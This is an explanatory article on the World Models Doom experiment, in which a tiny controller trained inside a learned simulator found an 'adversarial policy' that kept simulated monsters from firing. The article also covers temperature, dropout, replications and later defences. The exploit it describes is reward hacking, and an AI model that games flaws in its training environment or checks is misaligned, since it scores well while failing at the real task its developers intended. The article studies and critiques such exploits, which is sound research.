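# The World Models Doom exploit: how an agent gamed its own learned simulation

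## The game, the learned simulation and the agent

The World Models Doom exploit arose in a machine learning experiment described in *World Models* (2018). David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller, the agent, inside a neural network's simulation of a level of the shooter Doom. In early runs, the agent did well in the simulation by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing, which isn't possible in the real game.

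The work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on the agent's current input. Some agents also use a world model, a learned model that predicts what the environment will do next, given the agent's action. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the World Models paper, notes that most earlier researchers who built such models still trained their policies in the actual environment. In the Doom experiment, the agent learned its policy entirely from the model's predictions.

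### Take Cover

The level is Take Cover, a scenario in ViZDoom, a research platform that lets programs play Doom from screen images. According to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, the player starts at the middle of the longer wall of a rectangular room. A couple of monsters appear at random places along the opposite wall and throw fireballs, and more monsters arrive as time passes. The player cannot shoot back and has only two buttons, left and right, so at every step the agent moves left, moves right or stays where it is. Hits reduce the player's health. A rollout is one play-through of an environment, from the start until the player dies or reaches the time limit.

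The reward is the number of time steps survived. A rollout lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute of play, and the task counts as solved when the agent survives more than 750 steps (about 20 seconds) on average over 100 consecutive rollouts. These rules come from DoomTakeCover-v0, part of ppaquette's *gym-doom*, a bundle of Doom levels for the toolkit OpenAI Gym. Rewarding only survival hardly matters in the real game, because the monsters shoot no matter what the player does and the agent has to dodge to stay alive.

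### From recorded play to a dream environment

The authors first recorded the frames and actions from 10,000 rollouts of the real game, Take Cover, played by a random policy. A random policy lasts about 210 steps on average, or roughly six seconds, so the recordings contain about two million frames, most of them from the opening of a game. Monsters accumulate over time, so crowded rooms must have been rare in the data.

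The system built on these recordings has three parts, called V, M and C. V compresses images, M predicts the next compressed image, and C, the controller, chooses actions.

V is a variational autoencoder, a network whose first half turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector (z), and whose second half rebuilds the image from that list. The authors shrank each frame to 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and V reduced these 12,288 numbers to 64. V computes a mean and a spread for each of the 64 numbers, then draws the number from the bell curve they define. Training pushes the rebuilt image towards the original, and a second term in the training objective limits how much information the latent vector can carry. V's training used no information about rewards or the task. V reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which is useless to a player, but did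 not reliably reproduce the number of monsters.

M is an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, with 512 hidden units. A recurrent network works through a sequence one step at a time and carries its memory forward as a set of numbers, the hidden state. At each step M receives the current latent vector z, the action a and its own hidden state h, and it outputs a probability distribution over the next latent vector together with the probability that the agent dies (d):

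P(z at t+1, d at t+1 | a at t, z at t, h at t)

The authors trained M for 20 passes over the recorded rollouts. During training, M always received the recorded latent vector as its input, even when its previous prediction had been wrong. When M runs as a simulator, each prediction becomes its next input, so an error can carry over into all later predictions.

The form of M's prediction matters in Doom. The simplest way to train a network to predict a quantity is to have it output one best guess and penalise the squared error. Bishop's *Mixture Density Networks* (1994) points out that a network trained this way approximates the average of the possible outcomes, and that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. Ha's tutorial *Mixture Density Networks* (2015) gives the example of a robot arm that must reach a given spot. Several sets of joint angles will reach it, but their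 average will probably miss. In Take Cover, a monster either throws a fireball in the next moment or does not, and the average of those two futures is a frame with a half-transparent fireball, which the game never draws.

A mixture output avoids the half-fireball. The network outputs several bell curves, each with a mean, a spread and a probability. To produce a prediction, the program first picks one of the curves according to the probabilities and then draws a value from it. One curve can stand for the future in which the monster fires and another for the future in which it holds still, and every sampled future is then one or the other. M uses five curves. Ha and Schmidhuber concede that this may look excessive, given that V describes each single frame with one bell curve, and defend it by the need to model discrete random events such as a monster's shot. Ellefsen and colleagues (2019),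 in *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?*, give the same reason for using such networks as models of environments in general. (A setting called temperature makes the draws more random when raised and nearly deterministic when close to zero.)

A simulated monster therefore fires only if the sampled future contains a fireball. M computes the probabilities of the possible futures from its hidden state and latest input, both of which depend partly on the agent's past moves.

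M outputs a probability that the agent has died, and the program declares death when this probability passes 50%. The program could have drawn at random here too, so that a 2% chance of death would kill the agent on average once in 50 steps. World Models reports that the cutoff was more stable, because death is improbable at any single step. But the cutoff also makes a position with a 40% chance of death at every step exactly as safe, inside the simulation, as a position with none.

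M can stand in for the game because it predicts both the next frame and whether the agent dies. *World Models* wraps M in the programming interface of OpenAI Gym, which takes an action and returns an observation, a reward and a flag for the end of the rollout. The result is the dream environment, an imitation of the game that M produces by running on its own predictions. At each step, C reads the latent vector and M's hidden state and picks an action. M takes in the action and updates its hidden state. The program then draws a new latent vector from M's mixture and checks the death probability, and the agent earns one more step of survival if it is still alive. None of this requires pixels. In the interactive edition of the paper, V turns the latent vectors back into pictures only so that people can watch.

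### The controller and how it evolved

The authors made C as small as they could. It has 1,088 parameters, compared with 4,446,915 in V and 1,678,785 in M. C is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its inputs are the 64 numbers of the latent vector and M's memory, which in an LSTM consists of a cell vector and an output vector of 512 numbers each. That gives 64 + 512 + 512 = 1,088 inputs, and C needs only one weight for each because it has a single output and no constant term. A squashing function brings the sum into the range from -1 to 1, and the program divides this range into thirds for left, stay and right.

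Of the 1,088 numbers that C reads, 1,024 come from M's memory. The authors included them because a single frame shows where a fireball is but not what will happen next, whereas M's hidden state contains everything M needs to compute its prediction. C does not receive the prediction itself.

*World Models* finds the controller's weights with CMA-ES (covariance-matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which searches by trial and selection. In each generation, the algorithm draws 64 candidate controllers, each a list of 1,088 weights, from a many-dimensional bell curve. Every candidate plays 16 rollouts in the dream environment with different random seeds, and its average survival time is its fitness. The algorithm then keeps the best candidates, which are the top quarter in the simplified account in Ha's *A Visual Guide to Evolution Strategies* (2017). It moves the centre of the bell curve to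 their average and re-estimates the curve's width and tilt from their spread around the old centre. The farther the best candidates lie from the old centre, the more widely the next generation is spread.

CMA-ES needs only the total score at the end of a rollout, so it doesn't have to determine which of several hundred moves led to survival, a difficulty for other reinforcement learning methods. But its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. Ha prefers CMA-ES for searches with fewer than a thousand parameters and considers it usable up to about ten thousand if the user is patient. This is one reason to keep C tiny and leave most of the system to V and M.

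Averaging each candidate's score over 16 rollouts reduces the effect of luck. Ha (2017), in *Evolving Stable Strategies*, had introduced the averaging for a simulated two-legged walker on randomly generated terrain, where a weak policy could advance to the next generation by drawing an easy map. With averaging, the walker scored over 300 points on average in 100 trials; without it, the best one scored 220 to 230. But averaging doesn't correct for flaws in the simulator. A trick that works in all 16 rollouts scores as well as real skill, and better if the skill sometimes fails. Ha encountered this problem in the same article, while using CMA-ES in a hand-built simulator to evolve a walking robot that carries a ball on its back. CMA-ES found a policy that let the ball slide into a hole made for the robot's legs and carried it there. Ha concluded that such a search will exploit any design flaw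 in its environment to reach its objective.

The final step moves C to the real game. V now compresses real frames, M updates its hidden state from them, and C reads V's output and M's hidden state as before. The interface and weights are unchanged, but Doom's own code now determines whether a monster fires, and M's hidden state no longer influences this.

### Car racing and the case for the dream

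The same paper has a second experiment, in which the authors trained a driver for CarRacing-v0, a top-down racing game with a new random track for each trial. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes, and earns reward for covering as much of the track as possible in little time. The architecture is almost the same:

| | Take Cover | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the latent vector | 64 | 32 |
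| Hidden units in M | 512 | 256 |
| Parameters of V | 4,446,915 | 4,348,547 |
| Parameters of M | 1,678,785 | 422,368 |
| Parameters of C | 1,088 | 867 |
| M predicts the end of a rollout | yes | no |
| Where C trained | dream environment | real environment |

The last row matters most. In car racing, C evolved on the real tracks, and M only supplied useful inputs. A controller that received the latent vector alone averaged 632 points and wobbled through the corners, while one that also received M's hidden state averaged 906 over 100 tracks, just above the 900 that the task requires. Errors in M's predictions could do little harm because the actual game generated the track and counted the points. A policy would have gained nothing by steering M into a false prediction. The Doom controller's exploit was therefore not available here, although the optimiser was the same and the controller had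 the same kind of access to M's memory.

The main reason to train in a learned simulation is that training in the real game takes so much play and computation. With 64 candidates and 16 rollouts each, one generation of CMA-ES uses 1,024 rollouts. The car-racing controller took 1,800 generations to reach its target, or more than 1.8 million drives in the actual game. For Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 real rollouts, less than ten generations' worth, and needed no more real play until they tested the result. The dream environment also runs without the game engine, so there are no images to render and no physics to calculate beyond what M has learned, and the whole simulation can run on the graphics processors already used for neural networks. Because M is differentiable from end to end, a controller could also be trained in it by backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks,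 which a conventional game engine does not permit. Ha and Schmidhuber also look beyond games to agents for the physical world, where every trial costs more than it does in Doom.

*World Models* states that the model can replace the environment if it is "sufficiently accurate for its purpose" and complete enough for the problem at hand. The procedure tests this at the very end, when C plays the actual game.

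## What the authors observed and what they measured

Some controllers that did well in the dream environment could not play the actual game. As evidence, Ha and Schmidhuber describe a trick they noticed in early runs and give a table of survival times for controllers trained in dream environments at five different temperatures. The table doesn't show how often controllers used the trick.

### The adversarial policy

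In the initial experiments, the agent moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent's movements made it disappear. A picture caption in the paper says instead that the fireballs disappeared after the monsters had fired them. The authors call the agent's behavior an adversarial policy, meaning one that does well by exploiting flaws in the world model but fails in the real environment.

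*World Models* reports little else about the exploit. It doesn't give the policy's virtual score, the share of rollouts in which the trick worked, or the temperature of the dream in which it arose. It says that adversarial policies in general fail in the real game. This trick could hardly have worked there, because Doom's monsters shoot no matter what the player does, but the paper gives no real-game score to show how badly the policy did.

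The description also includes a causal judgement that the agent's movements stopped the monsters from firing. M samples its predictions at random, so some rollouts might have had few fireballs by luck. M also has to simulate several fireballs at once and could have dropped one regardless of what the agent did. A direct test would restart the dream from the same state, with the same random numbers, and change only the agent's moves. Ha and Schmidhuber mention no such test. Their reading is still plausible, since M computes its probabilities partly from the agent's past actions.

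C is a very simple controller that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot plan. CMA-ES found the trick by trial and error, and it scored each candidate only on how long it survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor dodger survives 300 steps in 12 of 16 rollouts, but in the other 4 it happens to move in a way that stops the monsters from shooting, and it reaches the limit of 2,100 steps. Its average is 750 steps, the same as that of a controller that dodges well enough to survive 750 steps every time. CMA-ES would rank the two equally, and it would rank the poor dodger higher if the trick worked in a fifth rollout.

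Ha and Schmidhuber head this part of the paper "Cheating the World Model" and compare the agent to children who discover unlimited lives in a video game and never learn to play it properly. The comparison fits the result better than the process, because the children know which game they are avoiding. (Whether the case counts as specification gaming depends on the definition.)

### Why the dream could be exploited

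The authors' explanation is that M only approximates the game, so it will occasionally produce events that break the game's rules, much as a child who has learned that objects fall can still imagine a flying superhero. For example, they note that the dream environment does not keep track of the exact number of monsters. Presumably, it can lose track of fireballs too.

M's errors are also likely to be worse in some situations than in others. The task requires surviving 750 steps, five standard deviations above the average of the random policy that generated M's training data, so the data contained very little from long games. The search favours long survival and therefore pushes C towards the situations that the data covers least. Ha and Schmidhuber write that adversarial policies usually fail because they visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

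This doesn't fully explain monsters that never fire. Fireballs must have been common in the recordings, since they killed the random player. If M stopped producing them, the agent's movements must have put M's memory into an unusual state, perhaps early in the rollout. The authors could have checked this by measuring how unusual the adversarial policy's states were compared with the recorded ones, but they report no such measurement.

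Most of C's inputs come from M's memory, which, together with the current latent vector, is the complete state of the game in the dream. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory instead of just the screen. C can influence M only by moving left, moving right or staying put, so "directly" is too strong when they write that the agent can look for ways to "directly manipulate" the hidden state. But C can choose each move in response to M's memory. If some pattern in the memory tends to come before a shot, and a step to the left tends to break up the pattern, a few suitable weights are enough to make C step left at the right moment.

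In the real game, C receives the same inputs, but M's memory only tracks the game and doesn't control it. A controller that evolved to step left when the pattern appears will still step left, and M's memory may even change as it did in the dream, but the monster in Doom will fire anyway.

Access to M's memory made the agent a better driver in car racing, so it isn't a flaw in itself. The agent can use it to cheat only when the same memory also determines what happens next. How much the Doom exploit depended on this access is unknown, because the authors tested a controller without it only in car racing. A Doom controller that received only the latent vector might have found a similar trick, perhaps more slowly.

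### How temperature changes the dream

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the dream more random. They argue that a deterministic model is easy to exploit unless it is perfect. A trick that depends on an exact sequence of events works every time in a deterministic dream, but randomness keeps disrupting that sequence. Dodging a visible fireball should be less affected.

The temperature setting comes from Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, which describes a network that draws pictures stroke by stroke. Like M, the network outputs a mixture of bell curves. Temperature changes the curves' weights (their probabilities) and variances before the program draws from the mixture. It divides the logarithm of each weight by τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one, and it multiplies each variance by τ. In terms of the weights π and the variances σ², this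 is

π_k → π_k^(1/τ) / Σ_j π_j^(1/τ)

σ_k² → τ · σ_k²

The temperature τ changes the weights and widths of the curves but not their means. At τ = 1, the program draws from the distribution that the network learned. As τ falls below 1, the most likely curve gains weight and every curve narrows, until the output becomes deterministic as τ approaches zero. Above 1, unlikely curves gain weight and every curve widens. Ha and Eck typically set τ between 0 and 1. For Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber also used values above 1 to make the dream harder than the game.

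The effect on rare events is dramatic. Take a mixture of just two curves, one for "the monster fires" with a weight of 0.05 and one for "the monster holds still" with a weight of 0.95:

| τ | Weight of the "fires" curve | Average steps per shot | Width of each curve, relative to τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00000000000016 | 6 trillion | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.0028 | 360 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 |
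| 1.15 | 0.07 | 14 | 1.07 |
| 1.30 | 0.09 | 11 | 1.14 |

At τ = 0.1, the chance that the monster fires is about 2 in 10 trillion per step. One generation of CMA-ES runs at most about two million steps, so the monster would fire about once in three million generations. At τ = 1.15, it fires over 40% more often than at τ = 1.

The real M has a separate mixture of five curves for each of the 64 numbers in the latent vector, instead of a single "fires" curve. That makes 64 × 5 × 3 = 960 outputs for weights, means and widths, plus one for the probability of death, a total consistent with M's parameter count. The program draws the 64 numbers separately, and a fireball is presumably a pattern across several of them. If several numbers have to switch to an unlikely curve at about the same time, a low temperature suppresses fireballs even more strongly than in the example.

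Changing the temperature does not change the 50% cutoff for death. Ha and Schmidhuber mention that agents in high-temperature dreams sometimes die by sheer bad luck. In those cases, an unlucky latent vector must have pushed M's estimated probability of death above 50%. Fireballs in these dreams move less predictably than in Doom.

### Scores at five temperatures

The authors trained a controller in the dream at each of five temperatures, then tested each controller on 100 rollouts of the real game. The same trained M can generate all five dreams, because only how the latent vector is sampled has to change.

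| Temperature (τ) | Virtual score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | not given | 210 ± 108 |
| Previous best (OpenAI Gym leaderboard) | not given | 820 ± 58 |

The most striking row is τ = 0.10, where the controller almost always reached the time limit in the dream but died in the real game after 193 steps, about five and a half seconds. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to mode collapse rather than an adversarial policy. At this temperature the monsters fail to fire "no matter what the agent does", because M can't switch to the curves in which fireballs form. The agent therefore survives in the dream without having to exploit M.

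The adversarial policy worked in a dream where monsters could fire and the agent's movements stopped them. At τ = 0.10 the dream itself is broken, and every controller scores about the same in it. CMA-ES therefore has almost nothing to select for, and its final weights are close to arbitrary. This also explains the score of 193 in the actual environment, since the controllers had learned nothing about dodging. The authors write that such a policy underperforms even a random one, which scores 210, but the gap of 17 steps is too small to matter over 100 rollouts.

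The two failures are easy to confuse, partly because the paper discusses both in the same few paragraphs and uses the table to argue that temperature makes adversarial policies harder to find. cybertronai's *world-models-vizdoom-dream*, a 2026 rebuild of the experiment with a toy game in place of Doom, confuses them when it cites the paper for the claim that a deterministic dream lets C exploit M's idiosyncrasies. The authors describe a different failure for the most nearly deterministic dream in the table.

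The table doesn't give a random policy's score in the dream, which would have separated the two cases. If a random policy also survives about 2,100 steps, the dream has collapsed. If it dies quickly while C survives, C has learned either to play well or to exploit the dream, and its score in the real game shows which. The missing score matters most at τ = 0.50, where the scores look almost the same as at 0.10 but the authors don't explain what happened. In the two-curve example, the monster still fires a few times per full-length rollout at this temperature. C might have exploited M, or there might have been too few fireballs to learn from.

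### Did a higher temperature solve the problem?

Ha and Schmidhuber make the fairly modest claim that raising the temperature "helps prevent" the controller from exploiting M's flaws. The table supports this only indirectly, because it doesn't show how often the controllers at any temperature exploited those flaws.

Most of the improvement comes before the temperature τ rises above 1.00, the setting at which the program draws from M's distribution exactly as M learned it. The controller trained at τ = 1.00 averaged 868 steps in the real game, above both the required 750 and the previous best of 820. Raising τ from 0.10 to 1.00 added 675 steps, and raising it further to 1.15 added another 224. About three quarters of the total gain thus came from no longer suppressing M's less likely predictions, including the fireballs, and at most the remaining quarter came from extra randomness.

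Even this last quarter has two possible explanations, and the scores fit both. A higher temperature makes tricks less reliable, but it also makes the game harder, with more shots and less predictable fireballs. A controller might do better at 1.15 because it had more practice at dodging. The authors give this second reason when they write that an agent that survives the noisier dream will thrive in the cleaner original.

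The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over individual rollouts, so ±556 means that one controller's 100 games varied widely in length. cybertronai misreads this number as the variation between separately trained controllers. The standard error of the average over 100 rollouts is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 56 steps at τ = 1.15 and 51 at τ = 1.00. The difference of 224 steps between the two averages is about three times the combined error, so the τ = 1.15 controller was probably better.

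But this compares two controllers, while the claim is about temperatures. The table has one result per temperature, and the authors don't mention repeating the training with new random seeds. Results can vary a lot between repeats. In cybertronai's toy game, where a rollout lasts at most 60 steps, five complete training runs with identical settings produced dream-trained controllers that averaged from 25 to 51 steps. In Doom, Mufti's *World Models Implementation In Chainer* reached only 680 steps at τ = 1.15, though Mufti stopped the training early. Another rebuild, zacwellmer's *WorldModels*, averaged 849 steps in the real game at τ = 1.00, close to the original 868.

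Even if the results are right, the dream scores alone aren't enough to choose a temperature. Virtual scores fall with each increase in temperature, from 2086 to 732, while actual scores peak at τ = 1.15 and then drop. Choosing the controller with the best virtual score would mean picking the worst one in the table. Choosing the one whose virtual and actual scores agree best would lead to τ = 1.30, which barely passes the threshold. Ha and Schmidhuber call temperature tunable, but tuning it requires playing the actual game. Five tests of 100 rollouts each are easy to run in Doom, but they would be harder with a physical robot, where training in a dream would be most useful.

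The best setting of τ also depends on whether one prefers a higher average score or more consistent results. At τ = 1.30 the average was lower than at 1.15, but the standard deviation was only 139, and the authors describe this controller's strategy as less risky. The method also doesn't require a setting of 1.15. In his guide to the released code, *world models experiments* (2018), Ha trains the controller at 1.25 and tells users to expect an average of over 900 steps in the real game. He adds that about 200 generations are enough for decent results and that continuing to almost 1,800 improved them little.

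The experiment also lacks a comparison with ordinary training. Ha and Schmidhuber state in their appendix that they never tried to train the controller on the actual Doom level, which they used only to record random play and to test the results. The previous best of 820 came from someone else's agent, so it can't serve as that comparison. Evolving the same controller with the same algorithm on real rollouts would have shown by how many steps the dream's errors shortened survival. Without that test, 1092 could be close to the best that such a small controller can do, or far below it.

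## Repeat experiments and other remedies

Later researchers matched the original score at τ = 1.00, but not the improvement at higher temperatures. Several looked for other ways to keep a policy from exploiting its world model, and recent robotics work still relies on some of these methods.

### Rebuilding the Doom experiment

The code Ha released in June 2018 includes the controller trained at τ = 1.25, so anyone can check that training in a higher-temperature dream can work. But testing that controller can't confirm the score of 1092, which came from one trained at τ = 1.15.

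Wellmer and Kwok (2021) rebuilt the whole system in *Dropout's Dream Land*. They kept the original amount of recorded play and the original CMA-ES settings, but tested each finished controller on 1,000 real rollouts instead of 100, which cut the standard error of the average from about 50 steps to 16. Their plain world model scored 849 ± 499. This is the same result as the one from Wellmer's public code, so the two count as one repeat.

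Wellmer and Kwok write in a footnote that they were "unable to reproduce the temperature results". The footnote gives no scores, so a higher τ may have hurt, had no effect, or helped less than in the original. One possible cause is how a rollout ends. The original program uses the 50% cutoff, while Wellmer and Kwok describe a random draw with M's estimated probability. If they also used the random draw in their temperature runs, the extra noise may have killed good controllers more often.

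Kim, Zhou, Philion and colleagues (2020) built a different kind of simulator for the same level in *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN*. They trained one network to generate frames and others to tell them apart from real ones. A controller evolved in this simulator averaged 765 ± 482 steps in Doom, just above the required 750. For comparison, they used Action-LSTM, a simulator that learns only to reproduce the recorded frames. Its controller averaged 280 ± 104 steps, not far above the 210 for random play.

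Kim and colleagues also found an exploit in a learned version of Pac-Man. Their full simulator sometimes let the agent walk through walls. Agents trained in it learned to run into walls, which often got them killed in the real game. A simpler version of the simulator had nearly perfect walls. Agents trained in the simpler version scored 1.99 points in the real game, compared with 1.13 for those trained in the full version and 3.02 for an agent trained in the real game. The two simulators differ in more than their walls, but the comparison links a specific flaw to lower scores in the real game, which the Doom paper did not do for its agent's exploit.

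### Switching off parts of M

Wellmer and Kwok based their remedy on domain randomization, in which engineers vary the textures, lighting or friction of a hand-built simulator so that a controller can't depend on any particular setting. A learned simulator has no friction setting to vary, so they varied M itself with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Programmers normally use dropout only while training a network, to stop it from memorizing its data.

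Dropout has two roles here. While M trains, the program draws one random mask for each recorded sequence, which switches off each input and hidden unit with a probability of 5% throughout that sequence. M learns to make sensible predictions with some units switched off. Later, while C trains in the dream, the program draws a new mask at every step and raises the probability to 10%, so the same move in the same situation can lead to different predictions. The masks never remove the agent's action, because a zero in its place could mean "move left".

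Every 25 generations, the best controller plays another 1,024 rollouts in the dream. After 2,000 generations, the controller with the highest average in these tests plays the real game. There, M runs with all its units and only supplies its memory to C.

| Where the controller trained | Score in the real game | Real rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Original dream, τ = 1.15 | 1092 ± 556 | 100 |
| Dropout, new mask at every step | 933 ± 552 | 1,000 |
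| Plain world model, rebuilt | 849 ± 499 | 1,000 |
| Dropout, predictions averaged over 10 masks | 798 ± 464 | 1,000 |
| Dropout, one mask per rollout | 786 ± 469 | 1,000 |
| GameGAN | 765 ± 482 | 100 |
| Dropout for C's training but not for M's | 339 ± 90 | 1,000 |
| Action-LSTM | 280 ± 104 | 100 |

Dropout raised the plain world model's score by 84 steps, more than three times the standard error of the difference. But as in the original study, each score comes from a single controller.

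Real scores improved even though M's predictions did not. M predicted unseen Doom recordings equally well whether or not it had trained with dropout, and switching off units while C trained made the predictions worse. Real scores rose with the share of units switched off, up to somewhere between 10% and 20%. So a less accurate dream can be a better place to train, but M must first learn to work with missing units. When it hadn't, switching off units changed the game so much that the controller survived only 339 steps.

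Wellmer and Kwok suspect that a fixed dream is easier for C to exploit. Their scores fit this explanation, but also the simpler one that a varied dream gives better practice. The effect of temperature could also have either explanation.

They also raise two objections to temperature. The first is that it works only with a model that outputs probabilities. GameGAN outputs frames, so it has no distribution to widen. Dropout works with any neural network, which is a real advantage. Their second objection, that temperature makes one dream more random while dropout creates many different dreams, is less convincing. If the program draws an independent mask at every step, C is in effect playing one dream with an added source of chance. A mask that lasts for a whole rollout does give C different dreams, but that version did worse than the plain world model.

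The more important difference may be where the randomness enters. Temperature changes how a sample is drawn from M's output. Dropout changes the calculation that produces that output, including how M's memory responds to the agent's moves, and the Doom exploit presumably relied on that response.

The original 1092 is still the highest score in the table, as Wellmer and Kwok acknowledge. Its lead over 933 is almost three times the combined standard error. Dropout looks better only if temperature doesn't work, and they couldn't get it to work.

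### Would ordinary noise be enough?

NIPS 2018, which accepted the original paper, published its reviews. One reviewer asked whether the mixture and its temperature were needed, or whether adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to a deterministic recurrent network would be enough. M could then be much simpler.

Wellmer and Kwok tested noise only in car racing. They trained the driver in a dream, which the original study had not done. Without noise, the driver scored 399 points on the real tracks. A little noise in the latent vector raised the score to 455, and a lot lowered it to 147. With dropout, the driver scored 625. These results don't answer the reviewer's question, because Wellmer and Kwok added the noise to a model that already drew its predictions from a mixture.

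The 2026 toy version by cybertronai comes closer. Its M is deterministic, with Gaussian noise in place of the mixture. Cybertronai reports that transfer to the real toy game collapses without noise, but gives no score for that setting. With noise, the dream-trained controllers averaged 36 steps over five training runs, compared with 23 for random play and 57 for controllers trained in the toy game itself. Cybertronai also says dream training matched or beat real training in two of the five runs, but the table supports this for only one. In the other, dream training scored 51 and real training scored 60.

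The toy game also avoids the main difficulty. It has one fireball at a time on a five-by-five grid, so M rarely has to predict situations that could turn out in very different ways. In Take Cover, a deterministic M would produce half-fireballs, and noise would only blur them. Action-LSTM's poor score suggests that such a model is a bad starting point for Doom. None of these studies trained C in Doom with a deterministic M at several noise levels, which would be needed to settle the question.

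### Controllers trained on the real game

The original study had no controller trained on the real Take Cover. In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, Risi and Stanley (2019) evolved V, M and C together on the real task, but only for car racing, so their study doesn't provide one either.

Risi and Stanley's follow-up, *Deep Innovation Protection* (2020), did use Doom. It reports that a simple genetic algorithm failed at Take Cover but succeeded once networks with a recent change in V or M got extra time before elimination, so that C could adapt. The average score was 824 ± 492, well below the dream-trained controller's 1092. But this algorithm had to find more than a million weights at once, while CMA-ES had to find only 1,088 with V and M already trained. The gap therefore isn't evidence that training in a dream works better than training in the game.

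In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) used CMA-ES to train a controller on the real game. The controller attends to ten small patches of the screen. It scored 1125 ± 589, which is within the error of the World Models agent's 1092. They attribute the wide spread of scores in this level to fireballs that approach from outside the agent's view.

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) reports 959 steps over 400 test runs for the same design, trained with a smaller budget. Two new controllers, which look at whole regions of the image instead of patches, scored 931 and 1193. Scores for controllers trained in the real game range from 824 to 1193, and the best dream-trained controller falls within that range. Training in the dream may have lowered scores only a little, but none of these controllers is similar enough to the original design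 to prove it.

The 931-step controller tracks only the rightmost monster, ignores the fireballs and sways left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. The strategy works in the real game, so it isn't an exploit of a learned model. But it shows that a controller can pass the 750-step threshold without reacting to fireballs, and some dream-trained controllers may have done the same.

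### From noisy simulators to cautious policies

Researchers used noise to compensate for inaccurate simulators long before learned ones were available. Wellmer and Kwok cite *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, for the term "reality gap", which means the difference between a simulator and the world. That paper deals with simulators for evolving robot controllers. Temperature and dropout apply the same idea to learned simulators.

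Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers began to measure where a learned model was likely to be wrong. They trained an ensemble of several models on the same recordings and treated disagreement among them as a warning. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner and colleagues, 2019) kept imagined rollouts short and started them from real states, so that errors had little time to grow. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two methods from 2020 that make the policy avoid states where the model may be wrong. MOPO lowers the predicted reward where the models disagree, and MOReL ends the rollout when uncertainty gets too high.

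Either method might have blocked the Doom trick if the models disagreed about monsters that never fire. If they all made the same mistake, there would be no warning. A policy cautious enough to stay near the states in the random player's recordings would also learn little about long games.

Ensembles also work poorly with a controller that reads M's memory. Wellmer and Kwok tried two models in car racing. Switching models between rollouts gave 398 points, no better than using one model, and switching at every step gave -78. Each model stores its memory differently, and C has to work with both formats.

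### Repairing the model and planning in short steps

Instead of avoiding the model's errors, Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct them. A person sees two short imagined sequences and picks the more realistic one. M then learns to give the chosen sequence a higher probability. If ℓ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that M assigns to the steps of a sequence, the modelled chance that the person prefers A to B is

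P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

The person comparing sequences has to judge realism, not success. Someone judging success may prefer a sequence in which an agent reaches a maze's exit by passing through a wall, and so make the flaw worse. In Doom, they might prefer a game in which nobody shoots.

A model learned from such comparisons alone needed about a million of them to match what M could learn from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and concentrates its comparisons where an ensemble disagrees most. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correct predictions in a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting points for the comparisons were random. In the largest maze, twenty by twenty, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9%.

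In these tests, a program with access to the true game made the choices instead of people, and it never made a mistake. The tests measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but did not check whether a policy could still exploit the repaired model. A policy trained to seek high scores may need only one remaining flaw to do so.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) limits how long the agent relies on any prediction. At each step, a policy proposes five short sequences of actions, the method improves them using the world model, and the agent carries out only the first action of the best one. It then observes the real environment and plans again. In Doom, if the agent's plan assumed that a monster would not fire, the agent would observe the real monster one step later and could revise the plan.

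Spieler and Behnke checked for exploitation by comparing predicted with actual rewards, the same kind of comparison that revealed the exploit in the Doom dream at τ = 0.10. The differences were small, and they conclude that the policy "may not exploit the learned model". They attribute this to the short horizon (15 steps in this version) and probably to the constant replanning. But they checked only one task, swinging a two-part pendulum upright, and their agent kept collecting real experience during training, which C in Doom could not do.

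In other tests, planning further ahead sometimes made results worse, possibly because the model was inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a horizon within which a policy can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation. Removing a penalty for uncertainty lowered the pendulum score slightly, from 596 to 583, but raised the success rate at pressing a button from 67% to 100%.

### Training in learned video models

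Like the Doom agent, Dreamer 4 trains its policy only in a learned model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft. The agent found diamonds in 0.7% of its hour-long test games and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. It was the first to get diamonds without any practice in the actual game. The human play was also far better training data for the model than the random play used to train M in Doom.

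Several parts of the design make exploitation harder. The policy is first trained to imitate the human players, and later training penalizes it for moving too far from that starting point. The world model learns from a uniform sample of the recordings, without extra clips of successful play, to avoid "optimistic generations". The agent's task is not one of its inputs, so its predictions depend on the agent's actions and not directly on the goal. Adding a little noise to the past frames makes the model less sensitive to its own small errors.

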